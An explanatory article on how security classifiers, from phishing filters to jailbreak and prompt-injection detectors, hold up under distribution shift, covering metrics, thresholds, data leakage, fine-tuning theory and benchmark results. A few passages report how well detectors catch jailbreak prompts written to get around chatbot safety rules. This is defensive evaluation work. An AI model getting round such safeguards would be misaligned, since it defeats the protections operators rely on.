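# How Well Language Models Generalise in Security Classification When the Data Changes

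## Security classifiers, distribution shift and how both are measured

A security classifier is a program that labels an input as malicious or harmless, or gives it a score that a threshold turns into such a label. The input can be an email, a program file, source code or a chatbot prompt. These classifiers do very well in published tests. Hamid, Jha and Rahimi (2026), in *Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications*, separated phishing (email that impersonates someone trustworthy to obtain passwords, money or access) from safe email with 98.5% accuracy, using only weighted word counts. But their test emails came from the same public collections as their training emails. An organisation that installs a classifier will use it on email from other sources, written later and by other people. Many newer classifiers start from a language model trained on general text, partly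 in the hope that it will handle unfamiliar material better.

### From an email to a verdict

An invented message reads "Your mailbox is almost full. Confirm your password within 24 hours to keep receiving mail", followed by a link. A simple classifier turns it into numbers by counting the words and giving rarer words more weight, a scheme called TF-IDF. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Words like "password" and "confirm" raise the sum, and words typical of meeting minutes would lower it. If the sum is 2.2, the score is 0.90.

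Operators usually choose the threshold by deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate. *CyberCane* (Hakim, Afzal and colleagues, 2026), a study of phishing detection, describes the procedure for a false-alarm rate of 1%. The operator scores a set of held-out legitimate emails, and the classifier then flags any new email that scores higher than 99% of them. If that puts the threshold at 0.83, the classifier flags the mailbox message as phishing. The threshold depends on which legitimate emails are in the set. If the set had been full of genuine password notices, the threshold might have been 0.93, and the same message with the same score would have reached the inbox.

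A language model can replace the word counts. Developers first pretrain it, which means training it on large amounts of general text, typically to predict missing or upcoming words, before using any labelled security data. It can then represent a text as an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts lie close together. "Confirm your password" and "verify your login details" share only the word "your", so they appear nearly unrelated when compared by word counts, but their embeddings can be close. A developer may leave the pretrained model unchanged and train only a small classifier on its embeddings, as Hakim and colleagues did for one of their comparison systems.

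Fine-tuning continues a model's training on labelled examples of one task, adjusting its internal weights to fit them. For example, *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (2026) compares a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact pretrained model, with TF-IDF and logistic regression, using a training set of 65,804 labelled emails. The risk is that the model learns patterns the developer did not intend, because any difference that happens to separate malicious from non-malicious emails in that collection can help it reproduce the labels.

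In zero-shot use, the model classifies from instructions alone, without labelled examples. Hakim and colleagues prompted gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose model with downloadable weights, to return the probability that an email was phishing. This approach has no labelled training set for new mail to differ from. However, the operator must still pick a threshold, and the wording of the prompt now partly determines what the model treats as phishing, as the labels did before.

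### What changes when the data change

Write x for an input and y for its label. The joint distribution P(x, y) describes how often each combination of text and label occurs, and distribution shift is any difference between the P(x, y) of the training data and the P(x, y) that the classifier meets in use. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

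The standard forms of shift correspond to changes in one of these factors while its partner stays put.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), with no change in how inputs relate to labels. Raschka, in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, gives the example of a spam filter built into an email program. The customers' emails are much longer than the training emails and come from another time zone, but the features relate to spam in the same way.

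In label shift, the prevalence, P(y), changes, while phishing emails as a group and legitimate emails as a group look the same as before. Prevalence varies a lot in practice. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* reports that the daily share of spam in one user's mail ranged from 32% to 90% over a month. The level is far lower across organisations. More than 5% of the email that the network company Cloudflare analysed in 2025 was malicious, up 16% on the year before.

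Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), meaning that the same content becomes more or less likely to carry a given label. Fawcett's example is the "Nigerian money" scam, which asked for help in moving a fortune out of a Nigerian bank. The words "nigeria" and "assistance" became good predictors of spam only after the scam became common. Labelling practice can also produce concept shift, even when the emails themselves don't change. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* uses one pair of labels, phishing and legitimate, for six email collections, including the SpamAssassin archive of spam and ordinary mail. Hakim and colleagues exclude SpamAssassin's spam from the same task because it is not phishing. An advertisement for cheap pills may therefore be labelled phishing in the first study and left out of the second.

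The forms of shift overlap more than their definitions suggest. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that a change in prevalence can also alter P(y | x). For example, if a sentence occurs in 10% of phishing emails and 0.1% of legitimate ones, an email containing it is phishing about 50% of the time when phishing makes up 1% of all mail, but 84% of the time when phishing makes up 5%, even though neither group of emails has changed. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, a study of malware detection, note that a finite sample rarely allows anyone to tell the effects apart, which is why security researchers tend to call all of them "concept drift". Here that term means shift that develops over time.

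No method can cope with every possible shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the extreme case in which the inputs stay exactly the same but every label flips, so nothing in the new inputs would reveal the change. Correction is possible under narrower assumptions, such as covariate shift. A developer can then give more weight to the training emails that most resemble the new mail, using only unlabelled examples of the new mail. This fails for kinds of email that had no chance of appearing in the training data, because there is nothing to reweight. To classify those emails correctly, a model would have to rely on general knowledge from pretraining.

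### An opponent on the other side

The malicious inputs to a security classifier come from people who want it to fail, whereas in most classification problems the inputs do not change in response to the classifier. Fawcett notes that spammers have an interest in making the two classes, spam and legitimate email, indistinguishable. When filters began to search message text for "viagra", spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra", or put invisible formatting code in the middle of words, which split the words in the text the filter processed but left them looking normal to the reader. When filters began to weigh all the words in a message, spammers added harmless ones.

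This kind of shift depends on the classifier itself, and *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) uses that property to distinguish it from ordinary drift. It also tends to affect the malicious class more, because attackers change their behaviour in response to the filter, while legitimate senders mostly change theirs for unrelated reasons. Alam and colleagues likewise found that drift in malware mainly affected the malicious class.

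A fixed test set, even an unfamiliar one, cannot show how a classifier performs against an attacker who studies it and searches for its weaknesses, because the people who wrote the test messages had no access to that classifier. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) therefore recommend that researchers assume an adaptive attacker of this kind. They reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half at least partly lacked a suitable account of the attacker.

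### Counting hits and false alarms

Recall, or the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of malicious inputs that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are malicious, so when it is low, many of the alarms a person reviews are false. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), which is low whenever either is low.

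In a set of 10,000 emails of which 1% are phishing, a classifier with 95% recall catches 95 of the 100 phishing emails. Its false-positive rate determines how many of the 9,900 legitimate emails it wrongly flags.

| | 1% FPR | 20% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails caught | 95 | 95 |
| Phishing emails missed | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 99 | 1,980 |
| Precision | 49% | 4.6% |
| F1 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
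| Accuracy | 98.96% | 80.15% |

Even at 1% FPR, more than half of the alarms are false. At 20%, a person would have to open about 22 flagged emails to find one phishing message. Accuracy mostly fails to reflect this problem. A program that never raised an alarm would be 99.00% accurate, slightly better than the classifier in the first column.

Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that when attacks are rare, the false-alarm rate limits the performance of systems that monitor computer networks far more than the detection rate does. In the email example, reaching 90% precision at the same recall would require an FPR of about 0.1%. A false alarm also does harm beyond the one message it blocks. Fawcett cites the technology chief of a mail-filtering company, who held that blocking even a little legitimate mail defeats the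 purpose of filtering, since users then have to search their spam folders for missing messages.

Precision and F1 also depend on how much phishing the test set contains. At 95% recall and 1% FPR, precision is 49% when phishing makes up 1% of mail, 83% at 5% and 99% at 50%. In the merged collection that Hamid and colleagues used, 52% of the emails are malicious, so high precision or F1 on that data is weak evidence of performance on a real mailbox. Recall and FPR are safer to apply to a new setting because each is calculated from one class and is unaffected by a change in prevalence alone. They can still change if the emails within that class change. For example, the FPR can rise steeply if an organisation's legitimate mail differs from the mail used to set the threshold.

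All of these figures depend on the chosen threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a random malicious input gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC measures only ranking, a classifier can keep an excellent AUROC and still produce many false alarms. For example, if every email in a new mailbox, harmful or not, scores 0.1 higher than it would have before, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a threshold of 0.83 now flags every legitimate email that would previously have scored above 0.73.

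Another weakness of AUROC in security work is that it covers the whole range of false-positive rates, including rates no operator would accept. Arp and colleagues advise measuring the area only up to a tolerable FPR, and Hakim and colleagues stop at 2%. A simpler alternative is to report the TPR at a fixed FPR, such as recall at 1% FPR. The meaning of that figure depends on how the researchers chose the threshold. If they chose it on the test data, they have again measured ranking, using a threshold that no operator could have known in advance. To measure threshold transfer, they must set the threshold on one dataset, apply it unchanged to another, and report the resulting false-positive rate alongside the recall.

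### How researchers divide the data

The most common design is a random split, in which researchers shuffle all their labelled examples, train on perhaps 80% and test on the rest. In k-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into k parts and use each part once as the test set. With both methods, the test emails come from the same sources and years as the training emails. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, accepts this as a test of whether a model can separate the classes at all. It does not show whether the model will work next month, because random shuffling puts later messages into the training set.

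A split by time removes that advantage by training on everything before a certain date and testing on everything after it. This requires dates, which email collections often lack. Hamid and colleagues combined six collections, but two of them (Enron and Ling) had a subject, body and label but no date, so they could not split the whole set by time.

Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing splits the data by source instead of date. Researchers train on all datasets but one and test on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. Hamid and colleagues did this with a deliberately simple classifier that scored emails by how often they used words of urgency, trust, greed and similar appeals. On the four held-out collections that contained both classes, the AUROC averaged 0.71, close to the 0.73 from a random split of the same data. On the Nazario collection, which is all phishing, the classifier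 caught only 29% of the messages at its default threshold. They conclude that the ranking transfers to new sources but the threshold does not. That seems broadly right, but AUROC needs both classes, so the ranking could not be measured on Nazario, where the threshold failed worst. They also did not run the test on their separate word-count classifier, so it is unknown how much of its 98.5% would hold up on a new source.

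LODO is useful because it can expose shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to malice. Hamid and colleagues suspected one when they saw that technical vocabulary occurred almost exclusively in legitimate emails. When they removed it and two other suspect categories, the average AUROC on held-out sources stayed at 0.71, so either these were not the main problem or other shortcuts remained. A drop in performance under LODO is also hard to explain, because the held-out collection may differ from the training data in period, prevalence and labelling rules all at once.

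Any of these designs can fail through leakage, which occurs when information about the test data reaches the classifier during training. In email, leakage usually comes from near-duplicates. A phishing campaign sends the same text to thousands of people, changing only the name and the link, and a random split puts copies in both the training and test sets. The classifier can then label a test copy correctly by matching it to a training copy, without having learned to recognise phishing in general. Removing exact duplicates does not help much, because a copy that begins "Dear Anna" is not identical to one that begins "Dear Tom".

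*A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, which checks first for exact copies and then for pairs of emails with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.80, meaning that the pieces of text they share make up at least 80% of all the pieces found in either. For example, two 40-word emails that differ in two words share 38 of 42 distinct words (assuming no word repeats), a similarity of 0.90. Only the longest email in each cluster of similar emails stays in the data. On inspection, two candidate datasets turned out to be synthetic or to consist of variations on a few dozen texts. Hakim and colleagues keep the variants but assign each family of related emails as a whole to training or to testing, having found that a random split of one 2025 benchmark left 96% of test emails with a related email in the training set.

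Leakage can also occur in less visible ways. Researchers may compute word weights over the full dataset before splitting it, or make up for a shortage of attacks by copying and varying existing ones before the split, which puts near-copies of test emails in the training data. Arp and colleagues found leakage of some kind, which they call data snooping, at least partly present in 73% of the papers they reviewed. Pretraining can also cause leakage, however the dataset is split. Le warns that the contents of a language model's pretraining text are usually unknown and may include public benchmarks, and advises treating scores on those benchmarks as upper bounds. The SpamAssassin emails, for example, date from 2002, so a model may have seen them in pretraining even if they were held out of fine-tuning.

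## Why pretraining might help on unfamiliar text, and the first broad test

Language models are pretrained on a wide range of text, which makes benchmark scores harder to trust but is also the main reason to expect a pretrained classifier to do better on unfamiliar email. The usual argument has three parts. First, pretraining covers many words and styles that are missing from the labelled emails. Second, similar texts get similar embeddings, so a boundary that a classifier learns on one wording can also apply to another. Third, fine-tuning starts from these representations and tends to use the features that pretraining made easy to extract, which may include the general signs of phishing.

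### Paraphrases and unfamiliar words

Suppose the labelled set contains the phishing sentence "Verify your password to avoid suspension", and a new email reads "Confirm the login details or we will lock this account". The sentences make much the same request but have no words in common. A standard way to compare two lists of numbers, a and b, is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

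The numerator multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the products, and the denominator corrects for the overall size of the numbers. With word counts, each position stands for one word. The two sentences share no words, so every product is zero and the similarity is zero. TF-IDF only rescales the counts, so it does not change this. The weights logistic regression learned for "verify" and "password" do not affect the new sentence's score.

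Three invented numbers are enough to show the difference, though real embeddings contain hundreds. The scores below come from logistic regression with the weights 3, 1 and −3.

| Sentence | Embedding | Cosine with the first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify your password to avoid suspension | (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Confirm the login details or we will lock this account | (0.7, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.98 | 0.89 |
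| Tuesday's minutes are attached | (0.1, 0.2, 0.9) | 0.31 | 0.10 |

The second sentence gets a high score even if none of its words occurred in a labelled example.

Measurements on real sentences support the same conclusion. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, tested how well several methods matched human ratings of the similarity between two news headlines. The cosine similarity of word counts correlated with the ratings at only 0.27. RoBERTa, a pretrained model from 2019, reached 0.91 after fine-tuning on rated headlines. Part of that gap comes from the fine-tuning, because the word-count method was not trained on the ratings. But neural networks trained on the same ratings with older embeddings, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context, reached only 0.66 to 0.70.

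Similarity in meaning can also mislead a classifier. A genuine notice such as "Your password expires on Friday, please change it in the staff portal" is close in meaning to both phishing sentences, and the only real difference may be the sender's address or the link. A classifier that generalises well across ways of asking for a password could therefore catch more reworded phishing but also block more genuine notices.

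*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety rules, on unfamiliar attack strategies. Classifiers based on word counts confidently labelled 72.2% of these attacks harmless, because words absent from the training data had almost no effect on the result. Pretrained models did better, but their F1 scores varied widely: 0.645 for DeBERTa, 0.795 for Gemma-2B and 0.981 for Mamba-130M. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, scored less than 0.43 using word counts.

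The study credits Mamba-130M with capturing the intent behind an attack. But the test set had 3,196 attacks and only 100 harmless prompts, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 0.985. Mamba-130M's precision of 98.7% and recall of 97.5% imply that it flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts. At least some of its high recall may come from flagging too readily.

### Which features fine-tuning uses

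Researchers can check what a pretrained model already represents by training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on its internal activations while leaving the model unchanged. In *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (2026), a linear probe on a new model called CrossBERT scored about 13 points lower than full fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of standard language tasks. The paper attributes part of the gap to the probe's crude averaging of the model's outputs. Much of what these tasks require, though not all of it, is therefore easy to extract before fine-tuning.

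Fine-tuning also doesn't have to change a model's weights much. In one experiment, *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge whether sentences are grammatical, with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. One setting of the penalty cut the distance moved from 0.96 to 0.35 and left accuracy at 79.6%, compared with 79.7% without the penalty. Only the strongest penalty lowered accuracy substantially, to 74.6%. This supports the idea that fine-tuning mostly builds on existing features, but it doesn't show which of them the model uses.

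That matters because a training set usually fits several rules at once. If every phishing email in a collection has a subject line in capitals and no legitimate one does, then "asks for a password" and "has a subject in capitals" may fit the labels equally well. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built 20 such ambiguous tasks from artificial sentences. In one task, every sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences labelled 0 had neither. Each test sentence had only one of the two features, so the model's answers showed which rule it had learned.

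The researchers fine-tuned 13 versions of RoBERTa, pretrained on between 1 million and about 30 billion words. Most versions could learn either a surface feature or a linguistic one when the labels were unambiguous, even after little pretraining. When a surface rule and a linguistic rule both fitted the labels, the versions with up to 1 billion words of pretraining mostly followed the surface rule. The standard RoBERTa, with about 30 billion words, followed the linguistic rule fairly regularly but still often followed the surface one. The models were especially likely to rely on whether a sentence was in title case. Models evidently need far more pretraining to learn which features to use than to learn to represent them.

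The 1-billion-word models began to favour the linguistic rule when 0.1% to 0.3% of the sentences in the training set broke the link between the two features. In one task the standard RoBERTa needed only 10 such sentences in 10,000. A developer could try the same by adding legitimate emails formatted like those in the phishing collection to the training set. This would probably take more examples, because malicious intent is a much vaguer property than the form of a verb, and Warstadt and colleagues expect higher-level features to need more data.

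Pretraining can also make shortcuts easier to learn. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) compares DistilBERT with a linear model on a widely used collection of real and fake news. On a random split, DistilBERT had the higher F1, at 0.9993 against 0.9905. Its F1 was still 0.992 when the data was split by time, but it fell to 0.26 when the test articles covered different topics from the training articles, even though it had scored 0.9995 on validation data from the training topics. The proportion of fake news also changed between these sets, but DistilBERT did much worse than the linear model even on measures chosen to exclude the effect of that change. The most likely explanation is that DistilBERT had learned the link between topic and label more thoroughly than the linear model. Detectors of prompt injection (hostile instructions placed in text that an AI system processes) have a similar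 problem, because their underlying models encode which dataset a text came from.

### How fine-tuning can distort useful features

Even if pretraining supplies the right features, fine-tuning can damage them. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed this with a simple model:

f(x) = vᵀBx

Here B turns the input into features, and v, called the head, combines them into a score. B comes from pretraining, while v starts at zero or random values. Linear probing trains only v, and full fine-tuning trains v and B together.

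In a small invented example of the problem, x₁ measures how strongly an email asks for a password and x₂ how strongly it asks for payment of an invoice. Pretraining has produced a single feature, x₁ + x₂, which is exactly the right score. The training emails contain only password requests, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and a target score of 1. Linear probing raises v from 0 to 1. An email that asks only for an invoice payment, with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, then also correctly scores 1.

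In full fine-tuning the score is v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), with b₁ and b₂ both starting at 1. Training raises v and b₁ together and stops when their product reaches 1. With very small training steps, b₁² − v² keeps its initial value of 1, so training ends with v at about 0.79 and b₁ at about 1.27. No training email asks for an invoice payment, so b₂ stays at 1. The password email now scores 1.00 and the invoice email only 0.79, so a threshold of 0.83 would let the invoice email through.

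Kumar and colleagues proved a general version. When the pretrained features are good and the new inputs differ from the training data in enough directions, full fine-tuning has some error on the new inputs at every point in training, so stopping early does not eliminate it. They propose training the head first and then fine-tuning the whole model. In the example, v would already be 1 when fine-tuning began, so the training error would be zero and fine-tuning would change nothing.

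They tested the prediction on ten shifts between image datasets, such as from sketches to paintings of the same objects. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The two exceptions were test sets that other researchers had designed to resemble the training data closely. Full fine-tuning could also do better when the pretrained features were of lower quality. All ten shifts involve images, so the size of the effect on text is uncertain. The 13-point gap for CrossBERT suggests that probing also hurts performance when the features are inadequate for the task.

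Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied how much generalisation after fine-tuning depends on the pretrained features. They pretrained 278 small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data, and all did about equally well in pretraining. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new geometry task. Each training question used cities from the Americas or cities from the rest of the world, never both. Median accuracy on new questions of the same kind was 89%. On questions that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% across models.

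Models with poor features still fitted the familiar questions by reshaping those features. The models that generalised well tended to change less during fine-tuning. When Yang and Park trained a poor model to copy the internal representations of a good one, its accuracy on mixed questions rose to 28%, whereas copying the good model's outputs left it at 7%. They repeated the experiment with Pythia, a family of real but small language models. In the 160-million-parameter version, copying representations raised accuracy on unfamiliar two-step questions from 22% to 40%. A developer who chooses among pretrained models by their accuracy on familiar email could easily miss these differences.

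Another of their experiments suggests that pretraining needs to connect new material with other material as well as cover it. Some models were pretrained without any statements linking the Americas with the rest of the world. Later fine-tuning on such statements failed to join the two groups, and accuracy on mixed questions stayed low. Pretraining text about invoices may similarly be of little use if nothing in it connects them with fraud, though it is a stretch to apply a result from this artificial world to phishing.

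### A bound on error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit on a classifier's error in a new setting. One of their examples is a spam filter that a developer trains on the mail of current users and then gives to a new user. The labelled data come from the source domain S, and the new setting is the target domain T. For any classifier h in a family of classifiers H,

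ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ

The terms have the following meanings:

- ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the classifier's error rates in the target and source domains.
- d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) measures how much the inputs differ, as far as classifiers in H can tell. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of the source emails and some share of the target emails. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these shares over all pairs of classifiers.
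- λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier in H can achieve.

If the source error is 2%, the divergence is 0.10 and λ is 1%, the target error is at most 2% + 5% + 1% = 8%.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the share of target emails on which h and h* disagree. By the definition of the divergence, this share is at most ½ d_HΔH higher in the target than in the source. In the source, it is at most the sum of the two classifiers' error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

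A developer can estimate the divergence from unlabelled emails, roughly by training a classifier to tell source emails from target emails. The estimate adds a further term to the bound:

4 √( (2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′ )

Here m′ is the number of emails from each domain, d is the VC dimension of H (a measure of how flexible the classifiers are), and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. For a linear classifier on embeddings of 768 numbers, d is 769. With 10,000 emails from each domain and δ = 0.05, this term alone is about 4.9, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound therefore gives no useful numerical guarantee here, but it shows what transfer depends on.

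Pretraining could reduce the divergence. If paraphrases get similar embeddings, emails from the two domains may be more alike as embeddings than as word counts. Pretraining does much less to reduce λ when P(y | x) changes. Suppose 20% of the mail in both domains consists of advertisements for pills, which are labelled phishing in the source and legitimate in the target. Any classifier must be wrong about each advertisement in one domain or the other, so λ is at least 20% however good the embeddings are. If every label flips, λ is 100%. Measuring λ requires labels from the target, which the developer lacks.

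Making the two domains look alike is therefore not a safe goal in itself. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a counterexample in which a classifier has low source error and features that match across domains, yet fails in the target. In email, this could happen if half the messages in both domains mention passwords, but those messages are all phishing in the source and all genuine in the target.

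A change in prevalence also causes errors. If half the training emails are phishing and a classifier separates them perfectly, it flags half of them. If its features have exactly the same distribution in a new mailbox, it will flag half of that mail too. If only 1% of that mail is phishing, at least 49% of all messages will be false alarms. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives a general lower limit on the error in such cases.

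### The 2020 benchmark

Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether pretraining helps models handle unfamiliar text, using seven datasets, none of them from security. Four covered the sentiment of reviews: short film reviews by experts (SST-2), long ones by amateurs (IMDb), restaurant reviews from Yelp, and product reviews from Amazon. The others covered sentence similarity, reading comprehension, and whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they trained models on one kind of text and tested them on another, such as reviews of American restaurants and then reviews of Italian ones.

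The older methods included word counts and neural networks built on fixed word embeddings, either word2vec or GloVe. These networks included LSTMs, which process words in order, and ConvNets, which detect patterns in short runs of words. The newer models were BERT and its relatives, including RoBERTa and DistilBERT. The table shows some of the results, first on familiar text and then on unfamiliar text. The first three rows give accuracy in per cent, and the last two give the correlation with human similarity ratings, multiplied by 100.

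| Training text → new text | Word counts | LSTM (word2vec) | ConvNet (word2vec) | BERT Base | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short → long film reviews | 80.6 → 73.9 | 87.5 → 78.0 | 85.3 → 81.0 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
| Long → short film reviews | 85.9 → 78.3 | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.0 → 83.0 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| American → Italian restaurants | 87.2 → 81.8 | 88.0 → 86.4 | 89.6 → 89.4 | 90.8 → 91.6 | 93.0 → 91.8 |
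| Image → video captions | 39.7 → 4.4 | 75.7 → 38.3 | 81.8 → 62.0 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| Headlines → other news sentences | 26.8 → 10.1 | 66.2 → −1.9 | 67.4 → 9.8 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 91.3 → 75.5 |

The most telling comparison is probably between the ConvNet and BERT trained on long film reviews, because they were almost equally accurate on similar reviews but BERT was 4.6 points better on short ones. Elsewhere, the newer models often scored much higher on familiar text, which makes their smaller drops harder to interpret. For mild shifts, such as a change of cuisine, the ConvNet's performance held up about as well as RoBERTa's. RoBERTa's correlation still fell by 16 points between headlines and other news sentences, and BERT did poorly when Hendrycks and colleagues trained it on reviews of baby clothing and tested it on reviews of music.

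Some of the changes reflect the difficulty of the test text. In reading comprehension, most models trained on CNN articles did worse when tested on Daily Mail articles, and most trained on Daily Mail articles did better on CNN. A drop on new data can therefore mean that the new data are harder.

The study also asked whether a model can recognise that an input is unfamiliar, in which case a security system could send it to a person. The researchers trained models on short film reviews, mixed in unrelated text such as newsgroup posts, and used the model's lack of confidence as a warning sign:

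anomaly score = −max P(y | x), taking the maximum over the labels y

The anomaly score is the negative of the model's highest class probability. An input rated 60% positive and 40% negative scores −0.60, which counts as more unusual than the −0.99 given to an input the model classifies with 99% confidence. With a threshold that caught 95% of the unrelated text, BERT Large wrongly flagged 30.5% of ordinary reviews on average, compared with 88.4% for word counts. AUROC was 0.88 for BERT Large and 0.54 for word counts. On newsgroup posts, AUROC for word counts was only 0.17, meaning that the classifier was usually more confident about a post on motorcycles or computer hardware than about a film review.

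This is a large improvement, but having a person review 30% of ordinary email would still be impractical. The task was also easier than spotting a new kind of phishing, because newsgroup posts look nothing like film reviews, whereas phishing is meant to look like ordinary mail.

Larger models did not have smaller drops in performance. For example, BERT Large lost slightly more than BERT Base when moved from short to long film reviews. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, could reduce robustness. Between CNN and Daily Mail articles, DistilBERT lost 10.2 points and BERT Base lost 6.6, while RoBERTa gained 0.7. So it is risky to generalise from DistilBERT's failure on fake news to larger pretrained models.

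Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa did better than BERT Large because its pretraining data were larger and more diverse. That is plausible, although the two models also differ in other ways. The amount of text alone cannot explain the results, because BERT did better than GloVe with only about 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, compared with about 840 billion for GloVe. This may be partly because BERT's embedding of a word depends on the context, while GloVe gives the word the same embedding in every sentence.

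### Wrong labels are a different problem

Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*. They used many of the same models but changed the training labels rather than the text, marking some positive reviews as negative and vice versa in two sets of film reviews. Security data contain similar errors when, for example, users report unwanted newsletters as phishing.

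Their measure of robustness is based on how many percentage points of label flips it takes to change accuracy by one point, averaged over several levels of flipping. Pretrained models scored lower on it than LSTMs and a group of simple methods, but higher than ConvNets. The accuracies themselves look different:

| Model | No labels flipped | 30% flipped | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 85.6% | 64.7% | −20.9 |
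| Sum of word2vec embeddings | 80.8% | 80.5% | −0.2 |
| LSTM (word2vec) | 86.3% | 82.9% | −3.3 |
| BERT Base | 91.4% | 80.4% | −11.0 |
| RoBERTa Large | 94.9% | 88.7% | −6.2 |

RoBERTa lost more accuracy than the LSTM but was still the most accurate model with 30% of the labels flipped. Word counts lost more than any pretrained model in the comparison. The measure also gives very high values when accuracy barely changes. Over the first 30 points of flipping, the word2vec sum gets a value of about 130 and RoBERTa about 5, although RoBERTa is 8 points more accurate with 30% flipped. So the study gives a good reason to check labels before fine-tuning, but it does not contradict Hendrycks and colleagues on unfamiliar text.

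### Tests with newer models

Researchers have since built harder benchmarks. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one of these, BOSS, which Yuan and colleagues published in 2023. It covers five language tasks, each with one large training dataset and three unfamiliar test sets. Another survey, *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024), reports that performance on familiar and unfamiliar data in BOSS tended to rise together. The fake-news study and the experiments with cities are cases where this tendency failed badly.

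*LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, generalised better to unfamiliar text than smaller pretrained models and a simple word-based classifier when detecting machine-written Chinese. The paper attributes this to the model's broader pretraining and to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains small additions to them. The models differed in size, pretraining and training method, so the comparison cannot show which of these mattered.

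Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*. The team, mostly from the company Fiddler AI, trained 400-million-parameter models on about 29,000 prompts to recognise unsafe requests to a chatbot. They used both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and compared these models with an eight-billion-parameter model that worked from instructions alone. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless prompts that a model lets through.

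On familiar prompts, the best small model reached 84.6%, compared with 76.8% for the prompted model. On a set of synthetic jailbreaks, every small model scored 8 to 23 points below the prompted model. On harmless prompts that only sound dangerous, the small models raised false alarms on 27% to 66%, compared with 2% to 3% for the prompted model. Changing the threshold would not have closed the gap. The small models that produced a score had a higher AUROC than the prompted model in most cases on familiar prompts, but their AUROC was 0.026 to 0.343 lower on the three unfamiliar sets with safety labels.

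Both sides of this comparison relied on pretraining, so it provides little evidence about whether pretraining helps. It does suggest that a classifier trained on one labelled collection can become too closely tied to it. But the prompted model was also about twenty times larger, and its pretraining data may have included the test sets, so these differences may have contributed to its lead. LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed, and full fine-tuning both fell short on unfamiliar prompts, so fixing those weights was not enough to prevent the problem. This is compatible with the feature distortion theory, because the weights LoRA adds can still change the features.

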